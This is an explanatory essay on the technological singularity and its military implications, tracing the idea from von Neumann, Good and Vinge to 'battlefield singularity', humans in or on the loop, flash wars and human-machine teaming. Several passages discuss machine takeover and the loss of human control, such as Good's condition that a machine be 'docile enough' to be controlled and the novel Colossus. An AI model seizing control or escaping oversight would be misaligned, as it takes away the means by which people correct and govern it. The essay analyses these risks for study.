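# The technological singularity and military security: machine intelligence, human control and war

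## What the singularity is, and how the idea reached military thinking

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine-driven progress becomes too fast for people to foresee or control. Most people who take the idea seriously expect it to come, if it comes, through artificial intelligence (AI). Once machines can design better machines, each generation could speed up the development of the next. The idea matters for war because military power depends heavily on technology, and states that fear one another have a reason to build such machines even if they would rather not. Soldiers and strategists have since given the word a second meaning.

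### From von Neumann to Good

John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician, spent his last years on nuclear policy. He chaired a committee on intercontinental missiles and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. After his death, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann* a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be bringing on an "essential singularity" in history, beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. In mathematics a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, as 1/x does at zero, so the remark was a metaphor. Ulam paraphrases it in a single sentence and gives no mechanism. He adds that von Neumann had wrongly thought a new calamity extremely likely soon after the Second World War, perhaps because he had too much faith in game theory.

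Elsewhere, von Neumann came close to describing a mechanism. In lectures from 1949, quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he reasoned that simple automata can only build simpler ones, while automata above a certain complexity could build successors more complex than themselves, and that this process could become "explosive".

The full argument came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence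 far behind. After the first ultraintelligent machine, people would not need to invent anything else.

Most of this follows from the definition, but the explosion does not quite. A better designer may also face harder design problems, so the loop speeds up only if ability grows faster than difficulty. Someone must also build the first machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that nobody would bother to build a machine as clever as a man when human brains are easier to make in the usual way. Good replied, in a passage Barrat quotes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, that whoever could build a machine of ordinary intelligence could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

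Good attached a condition that, as Barrat points out, people who quote him often leave out. The machine would be the last necessary invention only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because it makes human control depend on the machine's cooperation. Good nonetheless opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In a biographical note that Barrat found among his papers, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from preventing a machine takeover.

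Good had worried about international competition from early on. In 1962, the year of the Cuban missile crisis, he wrote in a little-known chapter, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, that there should sooner or later be only one of these machines, under the control of the United Nations, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one first, he thought, the two machines could hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to join themselves into a single machine. He called this a possible route to world government, and his guess for the date was 1978. The tone is half playful, and he did not explain why Washington and Moscow would allow the merger. Good also had links to the defence world. In the acknowledgements of his 1965 paper, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, he thanks a typist at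 "IDA", presumably the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research body that works for the Pentagon.

Others soon imagined worse outcomes. In Dennis Feltham Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, the superpowers race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the computers takes over the planet. The same year, a writer named Cade, quoted by Muehlhauser, argued that a government that restricts what its machine may know will get poor advice, while one that lifts the restrictions has in effect handed over the country. Yet a nation led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, so somebody would build one, and everyone else would have to choose between obeying their own machine and obeying a foreign one.

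### Vinge and the argument from competition

The current name comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), given at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge argued that the creation of intelligence greater than human would bring it about. He noticed that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary progress in mind, and he thought that without superhuman minds such progress would produce only a glut of riches. The routes he considered were AI, computer networks that "wake up", biological improvement of the brain, and links between people and computers so close that the pair counts as superhuman. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

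Vinge then asked whether anyone could prevent the singularity, and answered that if it can happen, it will. He reasoned that every advance in automation gives its owner an advantage, which may be "economic, military, even artistic". A law against the advance would restrain only the people who obey it and leave the advantage to others, so work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. By the same logic, he argued, built-in safety rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous version.

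This argument works only if the advantage looks large enough to be worth the danger and states cannot check whether their rivals are keeping to a ban. Vinge asserted both conditions without testing them, and his example of a ban came from fiction. The argument is also in some tension with his claim that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. If that is true, the country that built the machine would not hold the military advantage, and a government that believed Vinge would have less reason to race. The argument is strongest where governments do not believe that claim, or where they expect a useful period of military advantage before they lose control.

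### Three meanings of one word

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for several different claims. Yudkowsky (2007), an American writer on the dangers of AI, separated them.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that new technology speeds up further technological progress, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong form, which Yudkowsky associates with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that change follows smooth curves and that one can predict roughly when AI will arrive.

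Vinge claims that the singularity is *a limit to prediction*. Yudkowsky calls this idea the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole. A person would have to play chess as well as a chess computer to know where it will move. The strong form of the claim is that nobody can say anything about the world after smarter-than-human minds appear in it.

An *intelligence explosion* is the feedback loop Good described. In Yudkowsky's strong form, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as each fission does in a growing nuclear chain reaction.

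The mild versions of these ideas support one another, but the strong versions contradict one another. Extending today's curves to 2099 means predicting what Vinge says nobody can predict, and assuming a steady pace that an intelligence explosion would break. If change only accelerates along a curve, a defence ministry can use the curve to plan purchases. If prediction fails, its long-range plans are worth little past a certain date. If there is an intelligence explosion, being ahead when it starts would matter a great deal, because a small lead might grow.

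None of these has to be a singularity in the mathematical sense, a point at which a quantity becomes infinite. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that steady doubling never reaches infinity. Growth would reach it in finite time only if the percentage growth rate kept rising as the quantity grew, and physical limits would normally make growth level off long before then.

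### AGI, superintelligence, and what "smarter" would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, about as well as they do it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes several competing definitions. OpenAI's is based on economically valuable work but does not specify what counts as "most" of it. Another, used in expert surveys, is based on whether a machine could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. Because the definitions differ, two analysts can agree about what machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

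Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar, comparing it with large organisations instead of individuals. (In 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which is a separate usage.) AGI and superintelligence describe what a system can do, while the singularity is a course of events that need not follow from either. Progress might level off after AGI arrives, or superintelligence might come so gradually that institutions keep up. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom raised the possibility that the step from human level to superintelligence would be very quick, perhaps a matter of days.

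A machine could outdo people by thinking faster, by existing in many copies, or by thinking better. Bostrom distinguishes these three ways in his book *Superintelligence*, and a reading group summarizes the relevant chapter in *Superintelligence 5*. To see how speed and numbers differ, suppose a staff officer needs 80 hours to write a plan for defending a port.

- A machine of the same ability that thinks 100 times faster finishes in 48 minutes.
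- A thousand copies at human speed do no better than the officer if the work cannot be split: after 80 hours there are simply a thousand plans. If nine tenths of the work can be split, the copies get through that part in about four minutes, but the remaining 8 hours still take 8 hours.
- A thousand copies that are also 100 times faster finish the divisible plan in about five minutes. In one day they do 2.4 million hours of staff work, or some 1,200 working years.

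A faster machine finishes any chain of reasoning sooner, while more copies of it help with work that can be divided, such as reading intercepted messages or searching software for flaws. Neither speeds up physical movement such as a ship's voyage, and a plan that depends on a reconnaissance flight still has to wait for the aircraft.

Hardware speeds give some reason to take such numbers seriously. Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons, according to *Superintelligence 5*, although a machine may need many more steps than a brain to reach the same thought. Genewein and colleagues cite a recent case in which AI translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Bostrom observed that once the first AI exists, each copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power,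 adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, which they calculate by multiplying 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, and rounding down. After ten years at that rate, computing power would have grown ten-billionfold, enough to run, for every copy running today, more copies than there are people alive. They add that better systems may each need more computing power. They also say that attackers and defenders would both use up much of the gain in contests such as cyber-defence, which is a large caveat for military purposes.

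Results may also grow more slowly than the number of minds. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one reader reported from his own informal counts that significant advances per scientist fell at least a thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the way science is organised, while others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. On either explanation, scientific output would probably rise by less than a millionfold with a million copies.

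The quality of thought is harder to measure than its speed. Vinge asked his readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to one human insight. He used "weak superhumanity" for greater speed alone and "strong superhumanity" for a mind that has thoughts people cannot have. He complained that most speculation deals only with the weak kind. Much military writing has the same limit, understandably, because a general can picture a faster staff but not an idea that no human staff would ever reach.

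### Some terms from security studies

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the other side that it would lose more than it gained. Between nuclear powers, it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a first attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example, because an attacker cannot disarm a country whose submarines it cannot find.

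A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. The neighbours arm in response, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted a war. Cade's nations face this dilemma because each is building a machine for fear of being ruled by another nation's machine.

A state starts a preventive war because it expects its enemy to be stronger later. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, responds to an assault that seems about to begin. Since preventive war is motivated by an expectation, belief in a coming intelligence explosion could lead a state to start one long before any such explosion occurred.

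### Two military uses of the word

Military writers sometimes use "singularity" to mean the pace of invention. *Security Transformation in Light of the Technological Singularity Hypothesis* (Sturzu and Dincă, 2017), a paper from Romania's national defence university, uses the term in roughly Vinge's sense and examines how a singularity would affect existing ideas of security. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022), a US Army major's thesis at the Command and General Staff College, counts five military revolutions in Western history, from the modern nation state to nuclear weapons. It proposes superintelligence as the next, one that could end American dominance if an adversary controlled it. The thesis is a student's work and carries no official weight, but it shows that Vinge's idea was in use inside an army. The history Hopkins gives slightly weakens his warning, because early adopters kept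 their advantage only until others copied them. A permanent lead would need something new, such as machines that improve faster than rivals can imitate them.

Other writers use "singularity" to describe the pace of battle. In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Kania (2017) reported that some thinkers in China's People's Liberation Army, including Chen Hanghui, foresaw a point at which human minds could no longer keep up with the speed of decisions in combat. The phrase "battlefield singularity" has since become established in American usage. CNAS's *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025) uses it for a tipping point at which AI replaces people in much of the military and war becomes too fast and complex for them to follow.

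A battlefield singularity could happen without superintelligence, or even general ability, provided machines react faster than people and both sides come to rely on them. An intelligence explosion could happen entirely inside data centres, without any military action. Fast drones are therefore poor evidence that AI will soon redesign itself, and an AI that does excellent research may still be no use to a gunner with two seconds to decide.

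## The view that war will become too fast for human judgment

People who expect a battlefield singularity claim that machines will make decisions faster than officers, though seldom that they will make better ones. They argue that the side that acts faster tends to win, so armies will hand over one decision after another, including decisions they would much rather keep. If they are right, people could lose control of combat without any government having chosen to give it up.

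### Why acting first pays

Military writers usually start from the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. For example, the crew of an air-defence battery observes when its radar picks up an aircraft. It orients by working out what the aircraft is, whose it is and where it is heading. The commander then decides whether to fire, and the crew acts. Whatever they do changes the situation, and the cycle begins again.

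Suppose one army needs thirty minutes to complete a decision cycle and its enemy needs ten. By the time the slower army shells a column of trucks, the enemy has had three chances to move them. The slower commander acts late and on outdated information, so each decision starts from a worse position than the last. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to produce this effect with Deep Green, a programme it ran in the mid-2000s. According to Kania, the software was supposed to predict how a battle might develop and offer the commander courses of action, to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle".

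Automating decisions shortens only part of the cycle. If moving and loading guns takes eight of the faster army's ten minutes, an instant decision still leaves a cycle of eight minutes. Automated decisions therefore help most where acting takes almost no time, as in cyber operations, radio jamming and the last seconds of missile defence.

### From approving each shot to watching

A person who is "in the loop" must approve each action a machine takes. Someone "on the loop" watches and can interrupt, and someone "out of the loop" has no part in the decision once the machine is running. Air defence was among the first fields to reduce the human role. CNAS (2021) traces this change to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, which led the US military to automate parts of its air defences, and to the later threat of atomic attack from the air, which sped up automation.

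For example, a ship might face thirty incoming missiles. They appear on its radar two seconds apart, and each would hit a minute after it appears. An operator needs ten seconds to judge whether a contact is really a threat.

With the operator in the loop, the ship fires only at contacts she has approved. When the thirtieth missile appears, after 58 seconds, she has judged five. If she takes them in order, she finishes after five minutes, about three minutes after the last missile has struck. If she skips the ones she can no longer stop, she can judge at most eleven before the attack ends at 118 seconds, so the ship never fires at at least nineteen of the missiles.

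So the captain puts her on the loop, and the system now fires ten seconds after a missile appears unless she stops it. She has time to check six of the 30 missiles (the first, the sixth, the eleventh and so on), and the system fires at the other 24 on its own. The ship's chances are much better. But the first shot may miss, and a ten-second wait leaves less time for a second, so the captain has good reason to cut the delay to five. With that delay, she cannot finish a single check before the system fires. She still has real power because she can switch the whole system off, but she no longer has a say over any particular shot.

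Nobody in this scenario set out to remove the operator. Five operators working side by side could keep up with this attack, but the ship would need ten if the enemy sent a missile every second, and a factory can build cheap drones faster than a navy can train officers.

The same thing can happen between armies. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons. In October 2025 he told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that senior American officers say they want people in the loop, although official policy does not require it, and that they have a healthy distrust of systems that sometimes get things wrong. He also recalled Bob Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, asking how the United States should respond if rivals "go to Terminators" that make bad decisions but make them faster.

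If both sides require human approval to launch weapons, neither is at a disadvantage. If one side drops the requirement, it gains an advantage until the other does the same, and then both have less control and neither is ahead. Both would prefer the original arrangement, but neither can see from outside whether the other's launchers still wait for approval, because the difference may be one software setting. This is the same as Vinge's argument about bans, and it holds only if speed wins battles.

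Jamming could also lead an army to take humans out of the loop, even in a slow war. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive human approval, so the army must either let it operate without human control or lose the use of it. Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy* reports that Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser, links the use of AI in drones to the contest between Russia and Ukraine over radio communications.

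### From Adams to hyperwar

The argument is older than today's AI. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, predicted that people would be unable to direct coming weapons because the weapons would be too fast, small and numerous, and the battles they created too complex. Even a swarm of slow drones can defeat a commander who cannot keep track of them all.

Chen Hanghui gave the idea its present name in a March 2016 article on how AI would change the rules of war. He expected that beyond the singularity, commanders would have to leave most decisions to machines. That same month AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Kania reports that the match prompted high-level seminars in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and she quotes a commentary that compares the board to a battlefield and the player to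 a commander. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because both Go players see the whole board and know the rules, while a commander must guess where much of the enemy is and whether incoming reports are true.

Chinese writers placed the singularity within a larger account of how warfare is changing. They call present-day warfare "informatised", meaning dependent on sensors and networks, and expect "intelligentised" warfare to follow, with AI as central as information technology is now. One general told the PLA that any military that failed to disrupt others would itself be disrupted. This warning reflected the PLA's fear of falling a generation behind the Americans again, as it had in the previous round of military computing.

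Kania's sources who foresaw the singularity still expected commanders to keep final authority. Commanders would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", no longer involved in each decision, while intelligent machines did most of the fighting. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who then directed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, thought the highest form of intelligence would combine people and machines. Kania found no consensus and no formal PLA strategy for AI, and she worked only from public writings, in which officers may speculate more freely than planners do.

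She also gives reasons to doubt that the PLA would readily hand decisions to machines. Its leaders centralise authority, and its commanders often bypass several ranks to direct small units themselves. Officers who will not trust a captain with a decision may not trust a program with it either. The PLA also belongs to the Communist Party, not the state, and software can embarrass the Party. In 2017 Tencent, a Chinese internet company, shut down two chatbots after they criticised the Party as corrupt. But distrust of subordinates can also make autonomy more attractive, because a general who doubts his captains may prefer a machine that carries out his intentions exactly. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to move to full autonomy soon, though it might be less averse to it than the US military.

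In the United States, John Allen, a retired Marine general, and the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain popularised the term "hyperwar" in 2017. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, from Marine Corps University, describes it as warfare in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the OODA loop. This goes further than most of Kania's sources, which keep a commander on the loop who still makes some decisions. The same work contrasts the idea with Marine Corps doctrine, which holds that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation" and requires experience and creative ability.

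Scharre's account is the most concrete of these. He argues that armies have squads, companies and battalions largely because one person can direct only a few others. Most team sports, he points out, put between five and a dozen players on each side, and he asks how anyone would organise football with a hundred players a side and fifty balls. Thousands of networked drones could coordinate on that scale, attacking from several directions at once, repairing their own communications network and responding together to what the enemy does. The people in charge would be like coaches on the touchline, able to change the general instructions but not to step into the play. He expects the change to take several decades, and he does not think it inevitable that armies will give up control altogether.

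### Flash war and the flash crash

Scharre worries most that nobody knows how to stop a war fought at that speed. He compares it with stock markets, where trading programs react to one another within milliseconds. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes, and the Dow Jones index was at one point down almost 1,000 points, but prices recovered most of the loss that afternoon. No trader had intended a crash. Programs responded to falling prices by selling, which pushed prices down further.

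A "flash war" would be the military version of a flash crash. In a hypothetical case, two fleets of armed drones are watching each other in a narrow strait. A group of drones on one side swerves to avoid a fishing boat. The other side's software classes the swerve as the start of an attack and jams the group's radios. The first side's software treats jamming as a sign that missiles will follow, so it fires. Each program has worked as designed, and both governments learn of the battle after it has begun.

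Markets deal with this by pausing trading. In 2010 a five-second pause in the trading of one futures contract in Chicago was enough for prices to steady, and exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. An exchange can do this because every trade passes through it and every trader has accepted its rules. It can also cancel trades afterwards, as exchanges did with thousands of them after the 2010 crash. Enemies at war have no common authority that can halt the fighting, and losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed. As Scharre says, there is no way to call a timeout, and a government that paused its own weapons would have to trust the other side to do the same.

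In other respects, the comparison with automated trading makes flash war look more likely than it is. A trading program can buy and sell all day, but missiles take time to fly, launchers run empty, and drones need new batteries, so a physical exchange tends to slow down after the first salvo. Governments would then have at least some chance to intervene, if their communications still worked. Cyber operations have fewer of these physical limits, and Scharre expects AI to spread fastest there. Testing is also harder in war than in trading, because banks have had many thousands of ordinary trading days to find faults in their programs, while two rival swarms might meet for the first time on the first day of a war.

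### How far armies have gone

For decades, machines have fired within narrow limits without a person approving each shot. Scharre notes that since at least the 1980s countries have had air and missile defences with an automatic mode. Once people switch it on, the system finds and shoots down threats by itself. Crews have seldom used that mode in war, and its wartime uses include a couple of incidents in 2003 in which American Patriot batteries attacked friendly forces.

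The US military is now building a large organisation around uncrewed weapons. In April 2026, Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, began setting up an autonomous warfare command (DefenseScoop, 2026). In June the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a national one under a four-star general, according to Novelly (2026), in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the US Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth wants it to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across all the services, with some of the powers over buying and organisation that normally belong to a service such as the Navy. A temporary team, Project Agincourt, has a year to prepare for the new command.

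In a memo of 30 November, the team's leaders say they plan to name a candidate for commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command working in an initial form by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new command of this rank needs a law from Congress. If Congress does not pass one, under the memo's fallback plan the secretary would delegate powers he already has.

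That fallback may matter because the start-up money was to come from a special budget bill whose passage was already in doubt in October (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*). Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that by late November Republican lawmakers saw the bill reaching a dead end. Support in the annual defence bill also looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

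Despite its name, the command is poor evidence that a battlefield singularity is near. Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons in quantity, adapt them quickly and "win the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the drone cost. Hegseth concluded from Ukraine that victory depends on a system able to adapt, whatever the type of drone. An army could do all of this with a human remotely piloting every aircraft. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) counts more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 24,000 counter-drone systems sent to American forces in the Middle East during 2026, but these figures don't show whether people or machines choose the targets.

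A better indicator is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that would let one person command many different drones, boats and ground vehicles. The Pentagon has offered up to $100 million in awards for it. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, operators would state the effect they want, and their limits, timing and priorities, in ordinary language, and the software would turn this into tasks for each machine. Max Strasiser, one of the two leaders of Project Agincourt, says this puts the operator "at the center of autonomous operations". It also puts her in the same position as the woman on the ship, because one person with fifty vehicles cannot examine fifty decisions at once. The share of the vehicles' actions she can check shrinks as the software lets her command more of them.

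Practice at the front still lags behind this prediction. Scharre observes that Ukraine and Russia fly tens of thousands of drones, but people steer most of them by remote control and the drones hardly coordinate with one another. Bondar said around the start of December 2026 that drones able to operate with little or no human help had not yet fulfilled their promise.

The ideas Kania found in journals have meanwhile entered official Chinese documents. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and Xi Jinping's report to the Party congress in 2022 called for faster development of uncrewed, intelligent combat forces. In October 2025 Reuters reported on a Chinese military tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs. It also reported that researchers in Xi'an said a planning system built on the Chinese model DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield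 scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Tenders and laboratory results show what the PLA wants but are weak evidence of what its units can do. Even if a machine can compare plans quickly, a commander can still take time to choose among them.

### Slow politics, bought time and costly mistakes

Most of a war takes place outside combat. Ships cross oceans, factories make shells, allies argue, and governments decide what they are fighting for and when to stop. Faster battlefield decisions shorten little of this, and better machines may even slow a war down, as they seem to have done in Ukraine. Scharre reports that drones over the front detect any force that gathers for an assault, so neither side can mass its troops and the lines hardly move. The war has lasted for years, even though individual attacks may be quick.

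People who hold this view can accept that parts of war will stay slow and still have a serious argument, because the slow parts protect human control only if the fast parts cannot settle the outcome first. A government whose navy lost its main fleet in ten minutes would still have plenty of time to think, but its choices would be much worse. Fast fighting usually cannot settle a long land war, but it might settle a fight between a few expensive ships or an attack meant to blind an enemy's satellites.

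Commanders can also give themselves more time to decide by spreading out their forces, hardening their bases and keeping reserves beyond the enemy's reach, so that nobody has to respond to a first strike within seconds. A government that is sure its missile submarines will survive a nuclear attack, for example, can find out what happened before deciding how to respond. Commanders can also decide before a battle which kinds of target a system may attack, in what area and for how long. A ship's captain might decide in the morning that anything flying low and fast from a certain direction is hostile.

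Both methods work, but each has drawbacks. Dispersal and reserves cost money and need room, and a ship that must guard a particular strait has little of either. When people decide early, they must judge before they know all the facts. The captain's morning rule is good, but it would fail if a damaged friendly aircraft returned low and fast from that direction. Scharre warns that AI systems often perform badly in situations unlike those in their training data, and an enemy will try hard to create such situations. Buying time therefore seems a strong answer for nuclear strategy but only a partial one for a crew under fire.

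Other critics doubt that speed brings victory. Gentry (2002), a retired US Army Reserve officer, attacked an earlier version of the belief, which held that faster data would lead to good decisions, then prompt action, then certain victory. He thought this story had "fairy-tale appeal" and noted that it required thousands of computer systems to keep working together in wartime. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, pointed out that analysts had already predicted in the 1960s that human performance would matter much less in combat. American air forces then expected missiles to replace the dogfight, and the first F-4 Phantom fighters carried no gun. After disappointing results over Vietnam, the Air Force added a gun and the Navy founded the Topgun school to teach its pilots to dogfight again.

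Whether a fast, fallible machine is better than a slow, careful person depends on how much harm mistakes would do. Suppose the ship's system judges all thirty contacts and gets 27 right, while the operator makes no errors but reaches only eleven. On an empty ocean, the captain should choose the machine. Beneath a busy air route, the choice is much harder because one of the three misjudged contacts could be an airliner. For warning of a nuclear attack, the careful person is the better choice, because one false alarm could do more harm than any delay.

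The Soviet Union tried automated warning in the 1980s with VRYAN, a system that gathered signs of an American surprise attack, such as growing stocks in blood banks. According to Scharre, KGB officers earned credit for sending in reports, so they filled the system with worthless data. A faster computer would only have reached the wrong answer sooner. There have also been too few surprise attacks of this kind to properly test whether modern AI could recognise one.

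The reply to Herr and Gentry is that the machines they had in mind did not make decisions. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* argues that every new weapon from the stirrup to the atomic bomb changed how people fought but left all the decisions to people, and that advanced AI could reduce people to a marginal role. The Phantom's missiles needed a good pilot because they could not fly the aircraft, a reason that would not apply to a system that can both fly and judge. As such systems make fewer mistakes, the objection that they are inaccurate will lose force in the fields where armies can test them. It will last longest where testing is hardest, including in the opening hours of a war between great powers.

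## The view that people and machines will fight best together

Many officers and engineers expect the strongest forces to combine people and machines rather than rely on either alone, because the two are good at different things. Defence ministries have reason to like this view, since it implies that they can gain a machine's speed without anyone giving up command. Researchers have now run hundreds of experiments to test whether such combinations do better.

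### Amplifying people instead of replacing them

One of Vinge's routes to the singularity was a close link between people and computers, which he called intelligence amplification. In 1993 he thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He expected this route to be easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in the human brain and AI researchers would have to solve them again.

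One of his more modest proposals was to change decision-support software, which he complained was too much like an oracle. He wanted users to guide the program as much as it guided them. Other proposals involved surgery. He estimated that a link carrying 100 bits a second into the brain would greatly help stroke patients, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second if surgeons could place the electrodes precisely enough.

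Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was also safer, but admitted that he could not. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", with instincts evolved over millions of years of deadly competition, and a machine designed from scratch might be gentler. This worry is greater for armies than for most institutions, since an army would presumably amplify people it had trained to fight. In a later talk, Vinge (2005) assumed that nobody could ban secret military research on amplification, and wanted much more public research to balance it. His best argument for amplification was that it might help researchers keep up with events for longer as a runaway approached, and so keep some control over them.

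Ray Kurzweil went further in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), predicting that people would merge with their machines, partly through tiny devices in the brain. He dated the singularity to 2045. If he is right, people need not fear being replaced by machines, because the machines will be part of them. But he also expected the artificial part of human thought to keep growing while the biological part stayed much the same, so nearly all human thought would soon be artificial. A general who thought almost entirely with software would be a human commander only in a limited sense.

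### From chess to the Pentagon

Vinge suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Garry Kasparov, who had lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997, tried something similar the next year in León, Spain, where he and Veselin Topalov played each other with the help of computers. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With computers they drew 3–3, because the machines cancelled out Kasparov's advantage in calculation.

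In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online chess tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer, or even a strong player who used a machine badly. Such teams became known as centaurs, after the half-human creatures of Greek myth.

Bob Work took up the idea as deputy secretary of defence. He led the Third Offset Strategy, an attempt in the mid-2010s to use technology to keep the United States militarily ahead of Russia and China, and he used the chess teams as a model for it. In this scheme the machine provides speed and memory, while the person provides context and judgment and takes responsibility for the result.

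Suppose a division is hunting for mobile rocket launchers in an area that produces 20,000 photographs a day. A program searches all of them overnight and marks 60 possible launchers. An intelligence officer knows that it is harvest time, when local farmers move grain under tarpaulins, so she rejects 25 of the 60. She signs off on the remaining 35, and if one of them turns out to be a school bus, she will have to answer to an inquiry.

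Armies already work somewhat like this. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, software that searches imagery and other data for targets. With twenty people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. These gains show that people with the software outperform people without it, but not how much the twenty people added to what the software could do alone.

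Such teams are also hard to put together. CNA (2017), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, warned that American forces had long struggled to make their advanced systems work together, which raised the risk of hitting friendly troops and civilians. It thought autonomous systems could make this worse.

Meanwhile, the chess teams lost their advantage. By the late 2010s, after programs such as DeepMind's AlphaZero, chess engines were so strong that a person who overruled one was far more likely to add a mistake than to remove one. Correspondence chess, played over months, still lets players consult engines, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws. People clearly improved the play of chess computers for perhaps fifteen years. War is much less orderly than chess, so people may remain useful in it for longer, but Work's model is no longer evidence that they will.

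### What the experiments found

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of some sixty years of hopes for human-machine partnership, calls the results so far a "performance paradox". The paradox comes mainly from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The study examined whether a person does better with AI than without it, and whether the pair does better than the better partner alone. People often confuse these two questions. The study calls the second result synergy. An army needs synergy to justify a team on grounds of performance, because otherwise it could use the better partner alone.

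The study measures differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

Results varied widely around this average. Teams did worse than their better partner alone when they chose between fixed options (-0.27). They seemed to do better when they wrote or designed something (0.19), although this estimate rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance. The biggest factor was which partner was better alone. Teams outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

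Vaccaro and colleagues discuss a set of experiments that illustrates this, using the same procedure and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the teams 90%. The results probably differed because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

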